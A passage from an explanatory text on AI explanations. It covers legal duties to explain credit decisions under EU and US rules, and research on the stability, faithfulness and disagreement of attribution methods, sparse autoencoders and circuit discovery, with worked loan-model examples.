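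The 2026 amendment didn't change this list, although it lets small and mid-sized companies use a simplified form. The duty to draw up the file is among those postponed, so for credit scoring it starts on 2 December 2027. Annex IV names no explanation method. Technical standards might eventually fill in the detail, but the only harmonised standard published by October 2026 concerned quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). If a provider filed a circuit, the resulting statement could depend on the settings used to find it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) turned circuits from one small model into Annex IV statements, and 73.2% of pairs of defensible settings gave different statements.

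### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, according to which people would benefit from learning that they were refused because, for example, they had recently changed jobs or already owed too much. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* cites the rule that a lender can't simply point to its internal standards or say that the applicant's credit score was too low.

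In its official commentary on Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for their decision, which must accurately describe the factors they actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In the running loan example, a notice that read "income" and "length of employment" might therefore satisfy the rule. It would be true and easy to read, but it wouldn't tell the applicant how much either factor would have to change.

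The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons from a scoring system. One acceptable method compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Another compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Like the choice of baseline in SHAP, the choice of comparison group can affect which factors appear most important. A lender that uses two factors can list both, but if it uses fifty, the comparison may determine which four it reports to the applicant.

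In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders using them must be able to validate the approximations, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample form if that item didn't reflect the real reason.

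The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, and the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" because the review was continuing, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The Act and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. But the withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit statement that a lender must check a computed explanation before relying on it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation.

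### NIST's four principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021, NISTIR 8312) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It separates requirements that the laws tend to combine. Its *explanation* principle requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, so a system could meet it with reasons that are wrong or that nobody can understand.

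Two further principles deal with those failures. *Meaningful* requires that the intended audience can understand the explanation. What counts as meaningful therefore depends on the audience, since a developer and a loan applicant know and want different things. *Explanation accuracy* requires that the explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from the accuracy of the decision, since a model can wrongly refuse a reliable borrower while the lender accurately explains why it did. Under the last principle, *knowledge limits*, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

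Phillips and colleagues point out that meaningfulness and accuracy can conflict, because an account detailed enough to be accurate may be too hard for most people to follow, and a simple, clear one may be incomplete. They also use "meaningful" more narrowly than the GDPR does. For NIST it means little more than "understandable", whereas the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's term to include truth and usefulness as well.

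Three elements recur across these texts: the reader can understand the explanation, the explanation is true of the particular decision, and the reader can act on it or contest the decision. The texts differ in how firmly they require each element.

| Text | Reader can understand it | True of this decision | Reader can act on it or contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), after the 2025 ruling | Concise and in plain language | The procedure "actually applied" | The main purpose of the right |
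| AI Act Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful" | Implied | Not stated in the article |
| Regulation B | Specific reasons | The factors actually considered or scored | Only partly, since the notice needn't say how a factor counted |
| NISTIR 8312 | The *meaningful* principle | The *explanation accuracy* principle | No separate principle |

### How a correct list of scores can fail

Suppose the lender gives the refused applicant the SHAP values from the earlier example, −0.35 for income and −0.45 for time in the current job. The lender has stated its baseline, an applicant with full marks on both, and has calculated the values correctly.

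The applicant may well not understand this list. The numbers are points on a scale the applicant has never seen, and they measure the distance from a perfect applicant. They add up to −0.8, but the applicant scored 0.2 and needed just over 0.6, so the list accounts for about twice the actual shortfall. An analyst would see at once that the baseline explains the discrepancy. Most applicants would need someone to explain what a baseline is, and would still have to work out what 0.45 points of job tenure means in years.

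The list can also be correct for the model but wrong about the decision. Suppose the lender's software first refuses anyone who has missed a loan payment in the past year, then runs the scoring model on every application anyway, for the lender's records. If this applicant had missed a payment, the model played no part in the refusal. The SHAP values would still be the same as if it had, and an auditor who recalculated them would get the same numbers, because SHAP only queries the model that the analyst gives it. The letter would describe a procedure that the lender didn't apply, and CK seems to have received roughly that kind of letter.

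Now suppose there is no such rule and the model did decide. The list is then true, but the applicant still can't learn from it how to get the loan. Raising only one of the two inputs, even to its maximum, would not be enough, so the applicant has to improve both, for example to 0.8 each, which gives 0.64. The list doesn't show this because the attributions are calculated without the pass mark. If the lender lowered the pass mark to 0.45, raising tenure above 0.9 would be enough by itself, but the attributions would stay the same.

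A more useful letter would tell the applicant that they would have received the loan with 0.8 for both income and tenure, expressed in money and years, and that improving only one would not have been enough. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of statement. The lender could still choose which target to mention, since 0.7 for income and 0.9 for tenure would also have worked. Such a letter may not help someone who wants to contest the decision. An applicant who thinks a lender had no right to consider their postcode needs to know that it counted, and advice to move house would not help them.

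None of these laws prescribes one way of producing an explanation. A search program could find the 0.8 figures, or a loan officer or language model could write the sentence. The lender could then check the explanation by running its lending model on a few changed applications. Applicants can't do that without access to the model, so they depend on a regulator or court to check for them.

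## Whether explanations change only when they should

A regulator with access to the lender's model can test an explanation by changing something and recalculating the explanation. If the change alters the reasons for the model's decision, the explanation should change too. This requirement is called *dependence*. If the reasons stay the same, the explanation should also stay the same, which is called *stability*.

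A worthless explanation can easily meet one requirement without the other. A letter that gives income as the reason for every refusal is perfectly stable, while a list of random numbers that software redraws for each new model changes whenever the model does.

An explanation's stability also depends on what the analyst holds fixed. In exact repetition, the analyst changes nothing, not even the random seed, so a computed explanation should come out the same. In resampling, the analyst replaces the examples the procedure learned from with others from the same source. The analyst can also make a small change to the input that shouldn't matter, such as replacing a word with a synonym. A procedure can give identical results under exact repetition and still give very different ones under resampling or small input changes.

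### Tests that randomise the model

Suppose the lender's software explains each refusal by naming whichever of the applicant's two inputs is lower. For the applicant with 0.5 for income and 0.4 for tenure, it names tenure, which SHAP with the full-marks baseline also ranks first. These explanations don't depend on the model, so the software would still name tenure if the lender switched to a model that considers only income.

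Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some widely used saliency methods can produce heat maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector. An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no model.

They proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until no learned weights are left. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps, and they recalculated the heat maps after each one. The second test shuffles the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven", and trains a new network on the result. Such a network can memorise the wrong labels (theirs reached over 95% accuracy on the training images) but does no better than guessing on new images.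 A method that explains what a network has learned about digits should give different maps for this network and one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, also failed.

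Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, the map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so shapes from the input can appear in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have mistaken the outline for an explanation.

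Later work made it harder to treat these results as a ranking of methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the first test gives a better score for any difference between the maps before and after randomisation. Two maps of pure noise have almost nothing in common, so noise scores close to the best possible. Gradients in deep networks are quite noisy, which helps explain why they did well. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of an image with a blurred copy and checked whether the output changed as the map implied it should. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test.

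They also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, whatever its weights. So a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after someone randomises the upper layers. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, one such network, randomising a single layer could leave the outputs much the same, so the explanation should change little too. A tester should therefore check how much the model changed before faulting a method because its explanation didn't change.

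The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The earlier failure probably occurred because one object dominates an ordinary photograph, so a map that traces edges highlights much the same thing as a map that shows what the classifier uses.

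### Meaningful-looking features in untrained networks

Similar tests have since caused trouble for methods that look inside language models. To split a model's internal activity into patterns that a person or another model can label, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal values $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$:

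$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Only a few of the coefficients $z_j$ may be nonzero at once. Researchers hope this constraint makes each direction represent one concept the model uses.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model labelled 100 patterns from each autoencoder. To score each label, a language model read passages with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether those words had activated the pattern.

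In many settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as the labels for trained ones. The scores dropped to roughly chance in a control that gave each word a new random *embedding* (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) every time it appeared.

One pattern from a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only the label would probably think the network had learned something about power.

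A random network still has some structure, which partly explains the result. In most of the versions that Heap and colleagues tested, each word always enters the network as the same list of numbers. Random layers scramble that list consistently, so an autoencoder can still find a direction that responds to one particular word. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each direction responded to. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random models they stayed tied to one word or a few. The usual score didn't capture this difference because a direction that responds to a single word is easy to label. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, and the trained and random versions of the smaller models were easier to tell apart.

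In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the encoder stayed at its starting values, so it was largely a matter of chance which passages activated each pattern. These partly random autoencoders came close to normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on the labelling test and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether editing a pattern has the intended effect on the model.

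The comparison is less damning with a third version, because it let each direction move away from its random start until its cosine similarity to that start fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. But Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, so they could check how many each autoencoder recovered. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real data, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a model's internal values fairly well from the wrong directions.

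### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on AI models has the same problem, and that a random network can play the part of the salmon. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained model and then on $B$ randomised copies of it. If $k$ of the copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

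$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, so the test takes fairly little compute.

They applied it to *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal values. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results did. Probes on the last layers of a small Pythia model predicted where places are on the map significantly better than probes on copies with random layers, although the word embeddings already contained much of this information.

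A method meant to describe what a model has learned must give a different result when the learning is gone. Passing such a test is therefore necessary, provided the randomisation removes what the method is meant to describe. It isn't sufficient, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a low bar. Noisy heat maps can pass, and so can the checksum from the earlier example. Even a genuine finding may support a different claim from the researcher's. A probe might find the applicant's postcode inside the lender's trained model and not inside random copies, yet the model might never use the postcode to decide. To find out, the researcher would have to change or remove that information and see whether the decision changes.

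### Random samples and small changes

The loan model shows how much LIME's scores can depend on which random variants it draws. Suppose LIME used only three applications, with income and tenure of (0.5, 0.4), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6). The model scores them 0.20, 0.28 and 0.30, and the linear formula that fits these scores has coefficients of 0.4 for income and 0.5 for tenure. If LIME had drawn (0.7, 0.6) instead of (0.7, 0.4), the model would have scored it 0.42, and income would have become the more important factor, with a coefficient of 0.6 against 0.5 for tenure.

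Real runs use many more variants, so they usually differ less than this, and adding variants reduces the difference further.

Small changes to an input can also alter a saliency map while the model's predicted label stays the same, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews their study and others like it. In one of these, Sinha and colleagues (2021) changed fewer than 10% of the words in a text on average, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell by more than 20% for both LIME and integrated gradients. These researchers searched for the most damaging changes, so their results describe bad cases rather than what a typical user would see.

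### Circuit discovery as statistical estimation

A circuit might seem safer from these problems, since researchers find it by intervening on the model itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this and found that circuits can vary a great deal. Their starting point is the score that activation patching gives to one connection $e$ on one prompt:

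$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the real prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one, $M_e$ is the value the connection carries, and $Y$ measures the output, for example by how much more likely the model is to give the right answer than a wrong one. The score is the change in output that the swap causes.

A researcher can calculate a connection's score exactly for one pair of prompts. But a circuit is supposed to explain a behaviour across all prompts of a certain kind, so researchers need the average score over all of them. They only have a sample, so they estimate that average for each connection, keep the connections with the highest estimates, and drop the rest.

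Méloux and colleagues first calculated exact scores for connections in GPT-2 Small on the number task on which Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, and on a task that involves working out which person in a short story receives something. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half the mean score. This variation reflects real differences in how much a connection matters for each prompt.

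Exact scores take a lot of computation because they require rerunning the model for each of some 32,000 connections on every prompt. Most researchers therefore use approximations such as edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a connection's value by the gradient of the output. With this method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Averaging reduces the problem. Over 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean would leave an uncertainty of about 5% in the average, and one equal to the mean would leave about 10%. Even these small errors can matter, because the final step turns each average into a yes or a no. If the cut-off is 0.50 and two connections average 0.51 and 0.49, a slightly different sample could easily reverse their results.

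### Measuring the overlap between circuits

To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of connections that appear in both circuits by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If circuit A contains connections 1, 2, 3 and 4, and circuit B contains 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five distinct connections, so the index is 0.4. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no connections in common to 1 for identical circuits.

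They then bootstrapped each dataset, making 100 new versions by drawing prompts from the original at random with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They searched for a circuit in each version and compared the circuits in pairs. Across eight combinations of model and task, the mean overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

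The individual scores range from 0.33 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the number task to 1.00 for GPT-2 Small on matching verbs to their subjects. The perfect score isn't very impressive, because under most settings the search on that task returned a circuit with a single connection. Without that score, the mean would be about 0.50.

Méloux and colleagues also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same source. They didn't paraphrase the verb task, so the reported means cover different cases. The last column below shows the average of their figures for the five combinations included in all three comparisons.

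| What changed | Mean overlap reported | Mean over the five shared cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New dataset from the same source | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Reshuffling the same prompts changed the circuits more than collecting new prompts did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. This explanation seems incomplete, since a new dataset also brings sampling noise.

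Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the number task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one configuration gave a circuit of 28 connections. When Méloux and colleagues changed how the method combined scores and which replacement value it used, they got a circuit of 10 connections. The two circuits shared only 3 of their 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086, but were about equally good at reproducing the model's behaviour, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. One possible reason is that a behaviour can have several valid circuits, though the instability doesn't prove this.

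Some overlaps were even lower, but the index can exaggerate a disagreement when circuits differ in size. In one comparison with an overlap of 0.016, a circuit of 7 connections lay entirely inside one of 448. The index also counts every connection equally, so the overlap could be low even when circuits share a stable core and differ only in the connections around it. There is some sign of such a core. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the number task in GPT-2 Small under varying conditions. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections ever appeared in these circuits, and the most common one was in 91.5% of them.

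They recommend reporting the mean overlap from at least 100 resampled datasets and suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, though they stress that this number is tentative. Only one of their own eight combinations reached it, the one with the single-connection circuit.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build resampling into the search itself. Their method deletes examples at random, runs an ordinary circuit search on what is left, and repeats this many times. A component goes into the final circuit if it appears in more than a set fraction $\tau$ of the runs, and stays out if it is absent from more than that fraction. Otherwise the method gives no verdict on it. Anani and colleagues prove that, with high confidence, the verdicts will stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ examples, where

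$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the chance of deleting each example. With $\tau$ at 0.95 and $p_{\text{del}}$ at 0.9, for instance, $r$ is 5, but each run then sees only about a tenth of the data. On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

This improves stability, but only against changes to the examples. A different search method or a different $\tau$ could still produce a different circuit. A search that ignored the model and always returned the same circuit would also be certified, so a separate test is needed to show that the circuit depends on the model.

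### Unstable explanations and unstable models

Sometimes an explanation changes because the model's reasoning changed. Ju and colleagues argue that the studies of fragile saliency maps overlooked this by assuming that a model reasons the same way about two similar inputs if it gives them the same label. But a model with only two possible labels would give two inputs the same label half the time even if its reasoning were completely random.

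Ju and colleagues showed that small changes to a text can change which words a classifier relies on without changing its verdict. They built a classifier for film reviews in two parts. The first part selects about 20% of the words, and the second sees only those words and decides whether the review is positive, so anyone can see which words the decision was based on without using an attribution method. They then replaced a few words with close synonyms, looking for replacements that would change the selection but not the verdict. When they could alter up to 10% of the words, they found a version of 31.8% of the reviews whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they could alter up to 20%, the figure was 50.5%. An attribution method that gave both versions of such a review the same scores would have been wrong about at least one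 of them.

The experiment by Ju and colleagues shows that instability alone doesn't prove an attribution method is at fault. But they searched for extreme cases in a model they had designed for the purpose, so their results don't show how much of the instability in earlier studies came from the models.

When an explanation changes, the cause is easiest to identify if the model and the input are both fixed. If LIME gives new scores with a new seed, the model can't be the cause. A change of settings is harder to interpret because it may also change what is being measured. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 Small shifted as they added more noise to the corrupted prompts, but different parts of the model may in fact respond to small and large disturbances.

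With resampled data, a researcher can compare exact and approximate scores on the same prompts. Variation in the exact scores comes from the model, and the difference between the exact and approximate scores is the approximation's error. Repeating the search with more data also helps. If the circuits become more alike, sampling noise was at least part of the problem.

When the input has changed, the tester needs evidence of what the model relied on that doesn't come from the explanation under test. Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models trained to resist misleading inputs, and leaving out low-confidence predictions, because the model's reasoning is then less likely to have shifted between the two inputs. A tester can also intervene on both versions of the input. Suppose an applicant writes "flat" where they had written "apartment", and the attribution for the lender's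 language model moves from job tenure to postcode. The tester can make the same change to the postcode in both versions and record how much the probability of "refuse" moves. If it moves much more in the "flat" version, the model probably did start relying on the postcode, and the attribution was right to change. If it moves equally in both, the attribution method is more likely at fault.

The tester should alter the input in several ways, because the result can depend on which one they choose. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods by removing or replacing words, and could make any of the three come out best by choosing how to change the words.

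If swapping "apartment" for "flat" did change the model's reasons for refusing a loan, a more stable explanation would be worse, because it would hide that change from the regulator.

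## Why attribution methods disagree

A circuit search can return different circuits for the same model when the settings change. Feature attributions can also change when the analyst switches methods. LIME may rank income first for a refused applicant, while SHAP may rank job tenure first for the same model and application.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods in their daily work at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the results disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

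Nearly all of them thought raw scores from different methods aren't comparable, so differences in the numbers didn't bother them. They were concerned when the methods disagreed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, or whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in each explanation. *Feature agreement* is the share of those features that the two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared features in the same position, *sign agreement* counts only those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* requires both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order any set of features the user picks. *Rank correlation* runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones,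 and *pairwise rank agreement* is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

In the loan example, the gradients for the refused applicant were 0.4 for income and 0.5 for tenure, while SHAP with the full-marks baseline gave −0.35 and −0.45. Tenure ranks first by magnitude in both lists, so rank agreement is 1, but the signs are opposite, so sign agreement is 0. Both lists are correct, because the gradients are positive when a small increase in either input would raise the score, and the SHAP values are negative when the applicant has less of both than the baseline.

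Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods, four datasets and eight models. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling-based version of SHAP), plain gradients, integrated gradients, gradient × input (which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input). The datasets covered criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, German credit applicants, news sentences and photographs.

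Disagreement varied a lot. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but the data had only seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which had 20 features. On the news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of image regions had a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients' and SmoothGrad's rankings of individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

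In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. Some reasoned that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it. Others chose by plausibility, picking the explanation that matched their intuition about the case.

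Fourteen participants had met conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven settled the conflicts with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to settle them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an explanation may be in an auditor's file because an analyst preferred the method that produced it.

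Later studies have found similar disagreement, although how serious it looks depends on the measure. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the COMPAS comparison and again found that the rankings disagreed. But when they compared each feature's scores across all defendants, most methods other than the plain gradient ones correlated highly.

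*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how SHAP and LIME explanations change when analysts enter a feature such as age in bands instead of as a number. Banding changed KernelSHAP's score for age by more than sampling noise in all six test conditions, but did so for LIME in only two. In the most extreme condition, 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP scores while the predicted class stayed the same. However, the feature rankings barely changed, so an analyst who reads only the rankings would hardly notice the effect.

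### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

People often prefer SHAP because Shapley values are the only way to divide a game's payoff among its players that satisfies four reasonable rules, or axioms. The shares must add up to the whole payoff. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. Two players who contribute equally in every situation get equal shares. If the payoffs of two games are added together, each player's shares are added too.

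With two players it is easy to see why only one division satisfies all four. Suppose player 1 alone would earn $a$, player 2 alone would earn $b$, and together they earn $c$. This game is the sum of three simpler ones. The first pays $a$ whenever player 1 takes part, so player 1 gets all of it. The second pays $b$ whenever player 2 takes part, so player 2 gets all of that. The third pays the remaining $c - a - b$ only if both take part, so they split it equally. Player 1's share must therefore be

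$$\phi_1 = a + \frac{c - a - b}{2}$$

The axioms determine the division only once $a$, $b$ and $c$ are given. In a real game, they come from the players' earnings. For an AI model, they depend on what the analyst takes a missing feature to mean, which the axioms don't specify.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with a simple model. The model takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first, so $f = x_1$. In the data, each input is 1 half the time, and the two always match. The analyst wants to explain the output for the input (1, 1).

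An attribution method can draw a missing feature's value independently of the known features. It can also condition on the known features, averaging only over cases that match them. Since the two coins always match, if we condition on $x_2$ being 1, $x_1$ must also be 1.

| | Independent replacement | Conditioning on known features |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
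| Expected output, only $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.25 |

Both columns follow the axioms exactly. The right-hand column gives $x_2$ credit even though the model never uses it. This is consistent with the rule that a player who changes nothing gets nothing, because the rule applies to the game, and in the conditional game, learning $x_2$ changes the expected output.

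Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement because it calculates what would happen to a program's output if someone set one input and left the others alone, which is what an analyst wants to know when asking what that input contributes. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning and treated independent replacement as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the right method, and that researchers who tried to improve it made SHAP worse.

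This seems right for someone who wants to know what the program does, but an auditor may have a different question. Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's postcode and $x_2$ their ethnicity, and the two match perfectly in the lender's data. An auditor needs the score of 0 to check whether the software reads ethnicity, but may prefer 0.25 to check whether its decisions carry information about ethnicity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this second position and concludes that both choices have serious problems. Conditioning requires an extra model of how the features are related, while independent replacement runs the model on combinations, such as (1, 0), that never occur in the data.

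Those impossible combinations can change the Shapley values. The models $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ give the same output for every real case because the coins always match. With independent replacement, their Shapley values at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), respectively. With conditioning, all three models get (0.25, 0.25), so the values don't show which inputs each model uses.

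This may help explain a result in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), which applies SHAP to different kinds of models. Models that made the same predictions still received different attributions, depending on the kind of model. SHAP uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so if models get different attributions under the same settings, their outputs must differ, either in the numbers behind their predictions or on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates.

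### Baselines and paths

Integrated gradients avoids the question of missing features by asking for a baseline, which raises a similar problem. Take the loan model, $f = x_1 x_2$, and an applicant with full marks on both inputs, whose score is 1. If the baseline is (0, 0), the straight line to (1, 1) passes through points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative with respect to each input is the value of the other, which is $\alpha$, so each input gets

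$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

Now suppose the baseline is (1, 0), someone with the highest income who has just started a job. Income doesn't change along the line, so it gets 0. The derivative with respect to tenure is 1 throughout, so tenure gets 1.

The model scores both baselines 0, so each set of attributions should sum to 1, and both do. An analyst therefore can't use completeness to choose between the baselines. The first suits someone asking why this applicant scored better than a person with nothing, and the second suits someone asking why the applicant scored better than a high earner in a new job.

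Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are 0.5 each, because neither input raises the output without the other. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ two-thirds and $x_2$ one-third. Shapley values use only the model's outputs at the four points where each input has either its baseline value or its actual value, while integrated gradients uses the slopes along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both methods are complete, meaning that their attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline, and each is uniquely determined by a set of axioms.

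### What nobody can infer from the scores

Even after choosing a method and a baseline, a user may draw conclusions that the scores don't support. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. They call a method *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

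A model with one input is enough to show the idea. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, the applicant's income is 0.5, and the baseline is 0. With one feature, completeness forces the score to equal the model's output at 0.5 minus its output at 0. Here are three possible models, which run in straight lines between the points shown:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Attribution to income |
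|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the applicant | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Falling near the applicant | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Flat near the applicant | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An applicant who sees a score of 0.5 for income can't tell whether earning a little more would help, hurt or make no difference. They can't tell from a score of zero either. If the model outputs 0.5 for incomes of both 0 and 0.5, income gets a score of zero, however steeply the output changes near the applicant's income.

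The general theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as rising and falling, and who relies only on the attribution. Call the first behaviour the null hypothesis. *Specificity* is the probability that the user correctly keeps it when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that the user correctly rejects it when the second behaviour is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the description. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, whatever rule the user follows,

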